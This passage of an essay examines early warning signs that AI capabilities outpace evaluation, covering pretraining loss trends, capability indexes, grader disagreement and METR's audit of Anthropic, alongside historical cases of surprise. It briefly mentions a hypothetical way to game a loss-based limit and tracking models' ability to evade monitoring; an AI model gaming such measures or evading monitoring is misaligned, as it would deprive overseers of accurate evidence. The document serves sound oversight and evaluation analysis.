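| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and higher mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to long-standing open problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | New abilities that people may have no tests for |

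OpenAI matched abilities to levels on its scale after the models existed. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level. An evaluator who learns that a new model has reached 0.69 on the scale therefore has reason to expect new abilities but doesn't know which ones to test for.

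### A sevenfold change of pace

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of four to ten times.

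At the new rate, the loss falls by about 0.117 in nine months, which would have taken 5.3 years at the old rate. That puts the record about 4.6 years ahead of its earlier trend, less than half the lead AI Impacts required for a discontinuity. The change of rate matters more for planning, because OpenAI would now need five or six months to go from 0.76 to the 0.68–0.70 range, instead of roughly three years.

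Pretraining loss is attractive as a warning sign because it changes smoothly and can be measured before anyone has written a test for the new ability. But it doesn't show which ability is coming. Howe tracked a component in small models that did show this, and it gave a much earlier warning than the loss did.

### What the loss leaves out

After pretraining, developers train models further with reinforcement learning, which is how they produced reasoning models that work through a problem before answering. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that the loss does not depend on this second stage. He was replying to OpenAI, and he published Anthropic's own loss curve. The figures below compare four OpenAI models on loss and on AECI, a capability index. They come from Kaplan's reply, as reproduced in oaoage's *Anthropic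 の研究* (2026).

| Model | Log-perplexity | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of these models, and the others had nearly equal losses. But o3 scored well above GPT-4.5 on the index, and 22 points above GPT-4o. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index.

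Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress is not reflected in a model's loss. Ivanov took 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicted each one's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from its loss and release date. Among models with equal loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of that pace (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) would have continued with no change in loss. Ivanov was unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' private models.

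Each developer measures loss on its own text, so only the slopes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves are comparable. Even within one company, a change in how a model divides text into tokens can change the loss per token. If a new method divides the same text into 10% fewer tokens, the loss per token rises from 0.91 to 1.01 even though the model predicts the text equally well. OpenAI changed its method between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the published record may not correct for this. If it doesn't, OpenAI's progress before 2026 was faster than it looks, and the acceleration is smaller than sevenfold.

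Training data can also distort comparisons between models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. They found that better data had improved efficiency 12-fold and better models only 3.7-fold. They chose not to compare the models by loss on one fixed text, because a model does better on text that resembles its training data. OpenAI's test text is code, and recent models have trained on more code. Ivanov's results weaken this objection somewhat, because the models Ivanov tested ranked similarly on code, web pages and miscellaneous text.

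A developer could also raise its model's loss on purpose. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is very capable but never writes the letter Z. The model gives every Z in the test text a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so its loss is infinite. An auditor would catch that trick but might miss a subtler one.

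No model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows the lowest possible loss, so we can't tell how much of the avoidable error a given drop in loss removes. A drop from 0.76 to 0.68 would halve the avoidable error if the minimum is 0.60, but would reduce it by only 17% if the minimum is 0.30.

### One break or two

The loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while reasoning made the models far more capable. The loss then fell steeply in 2026, but the trends in ECI and METR's own capability index didn't change at that time. Someone tracking only the loss or only the indexes would have missed one of these two changes.

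Three METR researchers suggested an explanation in December, Techkoll reports. Models differ in how well they use extra text written while working on a problem, and getting better at this can raise test scores with little change in the loss. OpenAI's models have relied on lower loss and better use of extra text in different proportions over the years, so the indexes could rise steadily even as the main source of progress changed. METR called this a possible explanation, in a note that had less review than its usual research.

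The faster fall in OpenAI's loss also has a possible mundane explanation. *gw's Shortform* (2026) cites public reports that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and an OpenAI executive's description of a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed its problems, applied the accumulated research and used computing power it already had. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, and METR thinks part of the difference may be that Anthropic's had never stopped falling. That fits gw's account fairly well. Two or three more models may be enough to show whether OpenAI's curve flattens once the backlog of research runs out, as it should if gw is right, or keeps falling steeply, as it should if AI-assisted research is driving it.

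A similar dispute concerns the capability indexes. Epoch AI found that progress on three of its four measures sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. The fourth, a set of unusual programming tasks, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has concentrated on other kinds of work. METR later estimated a twofold speed-up for Anthropic relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which would come on top of the earlier one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took this second speed-up as a sign that AI was already accelerating its own development.

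The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread still growing in late 2026, doubts that the whole field accelerated twice. Instead, nostalgebraist sees two companies that each roughly doubled their speed once, first OpenAI and then Anthropic in late 2025. Anthropic's models don't show OpenAI's earlier acceleration, and two doublings across the field would have made it four times as fast as at first. Anthropic's acceleration might then be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later than at OpenAI. The pseudonymous commenter dprkay, in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), replotted METR's graph and preferred a third reading, in which the Mythos models brought a sudden jump and the slope afterwards was 1.63 times the earlier one.

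How much warning evaluators can expect depends on whether the acceleration came from a new training method or from AI that speeds up AI research. A company can adopt a training method only once, but AI that speeds up research could cause repeated accelerations. We can't yet tell which explanation is right from the data, partly because Anthropic withheld much of what METR saw. An apparent acceleration can also be a false positive. If an analyst tests ten possible dates for a bend in a trend that never changed, and each has a 5% chance of looking significant, the chance of finding at least one is up to 40%. A sevenfold change is unlikely to be a false positive of this kind, but a change of 1.4 or 1.6 times could be.

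### Safety claims that rest on opinion

A developer's safety report can reach the same conclusion year after year while the evidence for it weakens. To detect this, an outsider could list every claim in successive reports that a model can't do something dangerous, and note whether the claim rests on a test the model failed, a comparison with people or the judgment of staff. If staff judgment supports one claim in ten in the first report and six in ten in the third, the evaluators no longer have a measured upper limit on most of the capabilities they list, even if all ten claims are still true. Anthropic's survey of 16 researchers about Opus 4.6 would count as one shift to staff judgment.

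This sign counts against honest companies, because one that explains how it reached a judgment looks worse than one that keeps citing a saturated test. Expert opinion can also be better evidence than a bad test. Sarma and colleagues list researchers' own assessments of how much AI helps them among the indicators worth tracking, along with time horizons and privately held tests. Relying on opinion becomes a problem when there is no other evidence left, especially if the opinion comes from people who want the product released.

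Some evidence is also secret. METR's agreement with Anthropic allowed it to disclose whether its findings depended on material the company had removed, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can at least use such a table to count how many conclusions depend on hidden evidence, and see whether the number is rising.

### Graders who disagree

Kinniment and colleagues put the problem in the title of their November update, where they described AI abilities as "getting harder to measure". One way to detect this early is to have two experts grade the same answers separately and see how far they agree. Some agreement is luck, so statisticians usually report

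κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two graders who each pass half the answers would agree 50% of the time by chance. If they actually agree on 90% of answers, Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.8. If they agree on 65%, it is 0.3. A drop that large from one model to the next, with the same graders, questions and marking scheme, suggests that the answers have become too hard for them to judge.

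Graders also disagree when questions are vague, so the questions have to stay the same from one model to the next. High agreement is not reassuring, because graders who cannot see a distinction will all miss it. An evaluator could learn more by checking who was right whenever a grader marks an answer wrong and the system stands by it. If one model wins 3 of 20 such disputes and its successor wins 15 of 20, the marks now reflect the graders' limits more than the system's. A very persuasive system might win arguments it should lose, so the check needs a proof, an experiment or a later event.

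The use of AI for grading is a weaker sign, since evaluators may just want to save time. As an experiment, three language models did most of the drafting of Sarma and colleagues' review of forecasting, but the people who directed and checked the work could presumably have written it themselves. To find out whether graders need AI, an evaluator can ask a few people to grade a sample of answers without it, taking as much time as they want. If they still can't reach a verdict, the evaluation depends on a system much like the one being evaluated.

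### Results nobody set as a test

In 2026, an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that mathematicians did not pose to measure AI systems. That December, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. According to 杨, OpenAI's staff had seen answers appear in the company's work chat to questions that researchers had pondered for years.

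A solution to an open problem is strong evidence that a system can do something in that field that its evaluators cannot, because very able people have tried and failed to solve it, sometimes over many decades. A test score is rarely evidence of this, because the test's author usually knows the answers. Scores also stop at full marks, whereas there is always another open problem to try.

A system's solutions to famous unsolved problems can easily mislead evaluators, because people seldom mention the failed attempts. A system that solved ten problems out of twelve is far more capable than one that solved ten out of ten thousand, but the headlines would be identical. Evaluators could fix a list of problems in advance and ask developers to report every attempt, with its cost and the amount of human help. A breakthrough in mathematics is also only weak evidence of ability at work that computers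 cannot check, such as running a company. In fields without famous unsolved problems, such as persuasion, a system could surpass the best humans without anyone noticing.

The developer's employees see these results first, so an outside evaluator's recognition lag also includes the months before release.

### A new excuse every time

Almost any single success could have an innocent explanation. The answer may have leaked into the training data, the problem may have been easier than it looked, or a person may have done the difficult part. If six successes need six unrelated explanations, each with a 30% chance of being true, the chance that all six hold is 0.3⁶, or about 0.07%. But if one leak could explain all six successes, the chance is still 30%.

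An evaluator can log each dismissed success with the reason for dismissing it, and read the whole log every few months. German naval reviewers blamed radar, patrols or treason for one loss after another, but never checked whether a broken Enigma cipher would explain all the losses together. A good entry also states what else would be true if the reason were correct. For example, if leaked answers explain a high score, the model should do much worse on fresh questions of equal difficulty.

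Choosing only doubtful successes invalidates the arithmetic. At the same 30% rate, about 60 of 200 successes would have innocent explanations, and someone could easily pick six of them. The log should also record failures. An enthusiast who blames one failure on bad instructions, the next on missing tools and a third on an unfair test is making the same mistake in the opposite direction.

### The missile gap

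The best-known false alarm about a capability gap began with a real breakthrough, the Soviet R-7 missile. The same type of rocket launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In 1958 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles within about three years, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

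In June 1961 the official estimate was still 50 to 100 launchers. By September, photographs from the first spy satellites had lowered it to between 10 and 25. The true number seems to have been about four, while the United States had several dozen.

The analysts correctly judged what Soviet engineers could build but misjudged how the government would use it. The R-7 was huge, expensive and slow to fuel, so the government deployed only a handful and waited for better designs. The estimate of 500 described what Soviet factories might produce at full effort. Evaluators can easily make the same error when a language model's loss falls steeply, which is good evidence about one ingredient of a capable system but much weaker evidence about the whole.

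The error lasted for years because when American analysts found no missile bases, one side of the debate could conclude that there were none and the other that the Soviet Union had hidden them. Satellites ended the argument within months by photographing the places where the missiles would have to be.

### How often an alarm is right

Even a good sign will give mostly false alarms if real gaps are rare. If 20 of 1,000 new AI models can do something dangerous that their tests have missed, a sign that catches 90% of real gaps will flag 18 of them. If it also flags 5% of the other 980, that adds 49 false alarms. Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or about 27%, are real.

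The result depends heavily on the base rate, which nobody knows for AI. With a base rate of 10%, the same sign would be right 67% of the time. With a base rate of 0.1%, the yearly rate at which AI Impacts found large, robust discontinuities in technology, it would be right less than 2% of the time. With a base rate of 2%, a second, independent sign of equal quality would raise the probability from 27% to 87%. But the signs in the table above often share a cause. The models behind OpenAI's steep fall in loss are also the ones that solved open problems, so an evaluator who counted those as two independent signs would be overconfident.

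An alarm that is wrong 73% of the time can still be worth acting on. Let C be the cost of acting, L the loss that acting would avoid if the gap is real, and p the probability that it is real. Doing nothing costs pL on average, so acting is better when

pL > C, or p > C/L.

If three more weeks of testing would cost $20 million and could avoid a loss of $1 billion, the threshold is 2%, so a 27% chance easily justifies the testing. If the only effective action is to abandon the model at a cost of $400 million, the threshold is 40%, and a 27% chance is too low. An evaluator can therefore act on weak signs when the action is cheap and require stronger signs as the cost rises. C should include the loss of credibility after a false alarm, since people who have responded to 49 false alarms may ignore the next real one.

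The rule gives poor guidance about extreme losses. If L is a million times C, a one-in-a-million chance justifies action, and every rumour passes that test. It is then more useful to compare the danger with others, because the same money and attention might prevent more harm elsewhere. The rule also assumes that waiting has no benefit. If better evidence will arrive in a week and the response would still be in time, waiting can be the best choice, as it would have been in the summer of 1961.

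### Tripwires

In their 2026 review of forecasts of artificial general intelligence, Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments set explicit triggers for reassessment. These are milder than tripwires, which are advance commitments to take a particular action when a measurement crosses a line. The triggers would only oblige officials to revise their assumptions. The review's examples include an AI system completing multiweek software projects by itself and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

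Their other advice also counts against tying an action to one number. They think combining several imperfect signals matters more than finding a definitive measure, and that different policies need different evidence. For example, planning for workers can wait for effects on employment, while security measures should follow what systems can do. The missile gap shows the danger of an automatic response, since a tripwire set at an estimated 100 Soviet missiles would have triggered one when the Soviets had hardly any.

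Kasper's engineers, the German navy's reviewers and Nokia's managers all judged warnings when they had much to lose by accepting them. A tripwire, which is a rule written before anyone's project or reputation depends on the answer, leaves less room for excuses. It also saves time. An incumbent that has 12 months and needs 9 of them to respond must accept the gap by month 3. If 3 of those 9 months would go to deciding what to do, deciding in advance moves the deadline to month 6.

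People can disagree about whether even the milder triggers have been met. The web browser and C compiler that impressed Cotra may already have met the first of Sarma and colleagues' conditions, depending on how much human help "by itself" allows. Whether the second has been met depends on what counts as research and how much automation is substantial, and the people best able to judge work for the companies concerned.

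Pachocki proposed that AI developers agree on common limits, based on the loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI systems had reached a stated milestone. Kaplan objected that a limit on the loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. He proposed also tracking general ability, the ability to evade monitoring and the speed-up of AI research. If Ivanov's result carries over to private models, a fixed limit on the loss could at most halve the pace of progress.

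Larsen and colleagues would support even a simple version of such a limit, though they prefer other ways of slowing down. They want a third party to judge compliance. Their main worry is that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, without using them. When the limit rose, or one company broke it, those methods could all be put to use at once, and the limit would have caused the kind of sudden jump in ability it was meant to catch.

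## What helped incumbents see a gap in time

Nobody yet knows whether a tripwire would make an AI developer act in time. Some incumbents have recognized a gap early without one, and their cases can test explanations based only on failures. If these incumbents made the same mistakes as those that failed, the mistakes cannot fully explain the failures.

### The radio beams of 1940

In June 1940 R. V. Jones, a 28-year-old physicist in British air intelligence, concluded that the Germans had radio beams to guide their bombers to English targets at night, although senior experts thought this was impossible.

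The first clue was a navigator's note from a bomber shot down in March. Today I Found Out's *Battle of the Beams* (2024) quotes a line from it: "Radio Beacon Knickebein from 0600 hours on 315º". An ordinary beacon transmits in all directions, so it has no bearing. According to HistoryNet, Jones inferred that Knickebein was a beam, and that a crew could fly along it and drop its bombs where a second beam crossed it.

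On 12 June an officer showed him a decrypted German message that linked a Knickebein at Cleves, near the Dutch border, with a position in Nottinghamshire. That afternoon, as HistoryNet relates, Jones raised the beams at a meeting led by Frederick Lindemann, Churchill's scientific adviser. Lindemann objected that such short radio waves travel in nearly straight lines and would pass far above England. A straight line that leaves the ground horizontally is, after a distance d, at a height of about

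h = d²/2R

above the Earth's surface, where R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 kilometres. Spalding in Lincolnshire is about 440 kilometres from Cleves, which gives a height of 15 kilometres. Normal bending in the atmosphere lowers this to about 11, still too high for a German bomber. Jones came back the next day with a calculation by T. L. Eckersley, Britain's leading authority on radio waves, which suggested that they would bend further. Lindemann changed his mind and wrote to Churchill.

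No one had found a receiver for the beams in the wrecked bombers. A prisoner had told a companion that the British would never find it however hard they looked, so Jones guessed that it was in plain sight. He asked the engineers who had examined the wrecks whether anything was odd about the equipment for landing in bad weather. According to a 1971 newspaper account, *German Bombers Misled by British Homing Device*, the engineers could not understand why it was so sensitive. Like Kasper's engineers with Canon's aligner, they had judged a part by its familiar purpose, but they had noticed the anomaly and Jones asked them about it.

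There was also evidence against Jones. NSA's *Beams from Germany* records that the first search flights found nothing and that aerial photographs of Cleves showed no likely antenna. At a meeting with Churchill on 21 June, one participant asked why the Germans would need a beam when British pilots managed without one. But a 1941 study of bombing photographs found that only about a third of the British crews who claimed to have attacked their target had come within five miles of it.

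That afternoon Eckersley disowned the way Jones had used his calculation, and officials leaned towards cancelling the remaining flights. Jones said he would make sure the prime minister knew who had countermanded his orders. During the night, Flight Lieutenant H. E. Bufton found a narrow beam near Spalding at 31.5 megahertz, and then a second beam. The two crossed near Derby, where Rolls-Royce built engines for British fighters.

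Air force officers judged what the Germans needed by their own practice, and an expert assumed the Germans could do only what his theory allowed. Britain still recognized the gap in time, so these familiar mistakes alone cannot explain why other incumbents failed. Jones could examine wreckage, prisoners' remarks and decrypted messages together, whereas the German offices that judged Enigma secure each had only part of the evidence. He also had a test that required few resources and whose result did not depend on anyone's theory, and he could reach someone with the authority to order it.

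The British also had enough time to respond. They recognized the threat about 15 weeks after the March note, and they were jamming the beams by the time heavy night bombing of London began 11 weeks later. The Germans then turned to a more accurate system. By Jones's account, British jammers were set to the wrong tone when the new system guided the raid on Coventry in November.

Much of the story comes from the memoirs of Jones, its hero, but Bufton's measurements do not depend on anyone's memory. It is harder to know how many other young scientists raised similar alarms that proved false, since they would have had less reason to write memoirs.

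Good scientific advice in one case did not guarantee good advice in the next. In 1943 Lindemann argued that reports of a long-range German rocket were a hoax, partly because British experts were thinking of the solid fuel in their own rockets. Jones believed the reports. The government took the threat seriously enough to bomb the research station at Peenemünde, but it could not stop a V-2 in flight.

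### Preparing to recover

An army might do better to prepare for its predictions being wrong. In *On Flexibility* (2011), the Israeli colonel Meir Finkel argues that armies rely too heavily on intelligence and on predicting the next battlefield, which generally does not work. He wants them to build forces that can recover from surprise. That requires a doctrine that allows for more than one way of fighting, varied weapons, commanders who are free to improvise, and a fast way to spread lessons.

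Marcus (2014), reviewing *On Flexibility*, describes its evidence as seven cases, four of recovery and three of failure. In the best outcome, an army recovers completely and devises a counter-move of its own. Neutralizing the damage ranks second, and reducing it ranks third. An army that cannot reduce the damage has failed.

The recoveries include Germany's response to chaff, strips of metal foil that British bombers first dropped over Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943. A strip half as long as a radar's wavelength strongly reflects its signal. The main German radars for aiming guns and directing fighters used a wavelength of about 54 centimetres, so the British cut strips of about 27 centimetres, which filled the screens with false echoes. The British lost only 12 of 791 bombers that night, or 1.5%.

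The Germans knew the principle from their own tests of foil, but Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, had restricted the work for fear that the British would get the idea. The quick part of the German recovery relied on a method that a pilot, Hajo Herrmann, had begun trying before the British used foil. He sent fighters to attack bombers by sight, in the light of searchlights and fires over the target. The air force expanded his units at once, and later fitted other fighters with a radar whose wavelength was about 3.3 metres, which the short strips hardly affected. On 30 March 1944 the British lost 95 of the 795 bombers they sent to Nuremberg, or 12%, though moonlight also helped the defenders that night.

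### The Sagger in 1973

Finkel's best-known case is the Israeli army's recovery from the Sagger, a Soviet anti-tank missile that Egyptian infantry carried in suitcases. Israeli intelligence knew before the October 1973 war that Egypt had the missile, but little of that knowledge seems to have reached the tank crews. According to the account on Weapons and Warfare, the crews had instead repeatedly rehearsed charging at infantry to scatter and crush them. The Egyptians had watched the exercises and knew where the tanks would go.

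More than half of the Israeli tanks in Sinai were out of action within about a day, though mechanics soon repaired many. One Israeli tank commander, quoted in TRADOC's *Soviet ATGM's* (1975), a US Army training bulletin, mistook men on the dunes for tree stumps before the men began firing missiles.

The Sagger missile was vulnerable because a soldier had to steer it all the way with a small joystick while watching both the missile and the tank. In the 27 seconds it took to fly 3,000 metres, a tank moving at 12 miles per hour could cover about 145 metres, which may be enough to reach cover. Gunfire near the operator could also spoil his aim. In American tests at 1,500 metres, the first missile had a 61% chance of destroying a fully exposed tank, but only 31% if the ground hid the tank's hull. If each of three missiles independently had those chances, the exposed tank would survive all three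 6% of the time and the partly hidden one 33%.

Israeli crews began to post lookouts who shouted when they saw a missile. The tank under attack moved, and the others fired towards the operator. In a survey reported by TRADOC, 70% of tank commanders said they could see the missile in flight. By most accounts, the new drill spread from unit to unit within days, before the army had written it down. Marcus stresses the freedom that Israeli commanders had to improvise. Still, on 8 October, two days into the war, a large Israeli counter-attack with too little infantry and artillery failed badly. The balance shifted on 14 October, when Egypt sent its tanks beyond the cover of its own missiles and lost at least 200 of them.

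The Sagger missile was less effective than its reputation suggests. TRADOC attributes a high share of the early Israeli losses to it, but CIA's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (1975) estimates that tanks accounted for at least 75% of the Israeli tanks destroyed over the whole war. The Israeli army could adapt its tactics to the Sagger, so the missile did not create a decisive gap.

This is also the main difficulty with Finkel's argument. An army must survive the first attack to recover, and his cases of failure include France, which fell in six weeks in 1940. Someone who already knows which armies recovered may also judge them more flexible, just as Fischhoff's students judged facts more relevant when they fitted the outcome, and Finkel's seven chosen cases cannot rule out this bias.

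Recovery from a surprise can also depend on intelligence. In *Intelligence and the "Unknown Unknown"* (2025), Shmuel Bar, a former Israeli intelligence officer, compares surprises from an enemy a country has studied with surprises from one it has neglected. He notes that Israel recovered quickly after the Hamas attack of October 2023 because it knew Hamas and Hezbollah intimately, but needed much longer against the Houthis in Yemen. The United States had few Japanese linguists before Pearl Harbor, and extra money could not produce more of them quickly. An incumbent that gave up on prediction and stopped collecting information would therefore recover more slowly.

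### Devil's advocates, red teams and warning offices

Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the binary*, proposes grading a warning separately on its analysis, its communication and how receptive leaders were. Jones's warning did well on all three. The warning about the Sagger was accurate but did not reach the crews who needed it, so better analysis would not have helped them.

A devil's advocate is mainly a remedy for flawed analysis. After 1973 Israeli military intelligence set up a review unit to argue against the prevailing view. Bar thinks that such challenges, and competition among the intelligence agencies, improved assessments, even if the agencies were partly competing for politicians' attention. He describes a useful method in which analysts start from far-fetched hypotheses and list the signs they would expect to see if each were coming true. But the unit still existed in October 2023, when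 Israel was surprised again. Either it challenged the belief that Hamas did not want a war and leaders ignored it, in which case a better advocate would not have helped, or it had come to share that belief and was no longer doing its job.

Betts had warned that an appointed devil's advocate becomes a ritual, and Bayes's rule shows why. Someone whose job is to object will object whether the assessment is right or wrong, so the objection has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should change nobody's mind unless there is evidence behind it. In a laboratory experiment published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that a person who really disagreed prompted more original thinking in a group than one who was playing devil's advocate.

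Red teams, which act out an opponent's moves, can produce evidence of a weakness rather than just objections. In 2002 the retired marine general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy side in Millennium Challenge, an American war game that cost about $250 million. He sent orders by motorcycle so that nobody could intercept them, and sank 16 warships in a surprise attack with missiles and small boats. But the organizers could overrule the result, and they refloated the fleet and restricted what he could do next.

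Official advice in the United States mostly recommends new offices. The Defense Science Board, which advises the defense department, proposed one in 2009 to assess rivals' capabilities, issue warnings and arrange responses. In 2013 the National Academies proposed a similar office for the navy. Both proposals relied on past cases and expert judgment, and neither compared organizations with and without such an office.

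In *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a Hoover Institution paper, Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) consider technologies that could upset economies and societies, not just weapons. They recommend red teams of scientists, continuous scanning of patents and publications, rehearsed response plans, and a devil's advocate for policymakers as well as analysts. They also want reviews of past surprises to examine why leaders had no plan, not only why analysts gave no warning. They admit that red teams fail when the players know too little about the opponent and end up acting as they themselves would.

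Their evidence consists of examples, some of which call for caution. They say the Soviet atomic test came at least five years earlier than American estimates, but the CIA's most probable date was less than four years after the test. Their most useful example is the Chinese AI model DeepSeek R1, which shocked American policymakers in 2025 but not most AI researchers, who had followed China's progress in published papers. On Ikani's scale, that was a failure of communication. Regular conversations between officials and researchers would have helped more than another analysis office.

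### Outside auditors at Anthropic

Outside audits are another remedy, and they have already caught errors in AI evaluation. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research and development. It agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic's staff survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and one missing answer had been counted as a "no". Without later evidence from other sources, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion.

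METR's next audit went much deeper. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted use of internal systems or unreleased models.

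METR estimated that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, and the public evidence for this comes mainly from Anthropic's capability index. On that index, progress became 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so one year brought roughly as much progress as two years had before. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and found no bottleneck holding progress back. But the speed-up might not extend to messier work, and if Anthropic's earlier progress was underestimated, the recent pace would look faster than it was.

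Access seems to have changed the auditors' minds. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Access also let them compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

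An estimate of 1.97 with any sizeable uncertainty leaves a substantial chance that the true value is above 2. The public sentence was therefore consistent with the private estimate but conveyed much more confidence, as did the reports of delays that Nokia's managers passed to their superiors. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, and also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

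Readers cannot check most of this, because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's report, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Partway through, the company also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety work and improving its models. It had commercial reasons for secrecy, and perhaps good safety reasons too.

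Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that the purpose of "employee-like access" is to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand. The arrangement meets one of the conditions that helped Jones, because METR could compare many kinds of evidence. It also partly meets the condition that helped Japan learn from China's defeat before Perry arrived, since the people who brought the news were not admitting a failure of their own. However, METR did have some interests at stake. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged it could lose future access by criticizing the redactions, and that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

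The audit had no test as decisive as Bufton's flight. Even the hidden evidence was ambiguous, and the tests behind the central estimate were increasingly saturated. METR also had no one with Churchill's authority to act on a warning. It could publish one, but it could not order another test or make Anthropic slow down. Officials who might do so would read only the redacted report unless they obtained the full one.

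A sealed forecast could provide part of the missing test. Before a model's release, auditors could use the secret data to predict its scores on tests that outsiders will run. They would publish only a cryptographic fingerprint of the forecast, a short code that would reveal any later change to it, and then publish the full forecast after the release. If it proved clearly more accurate than forecasts from public data, outsiders would have some reason to trust the auditors' reading of evidence that outsiders could not see. METR had access to Anthropic's own forecasts for a future model, but published none in its report.
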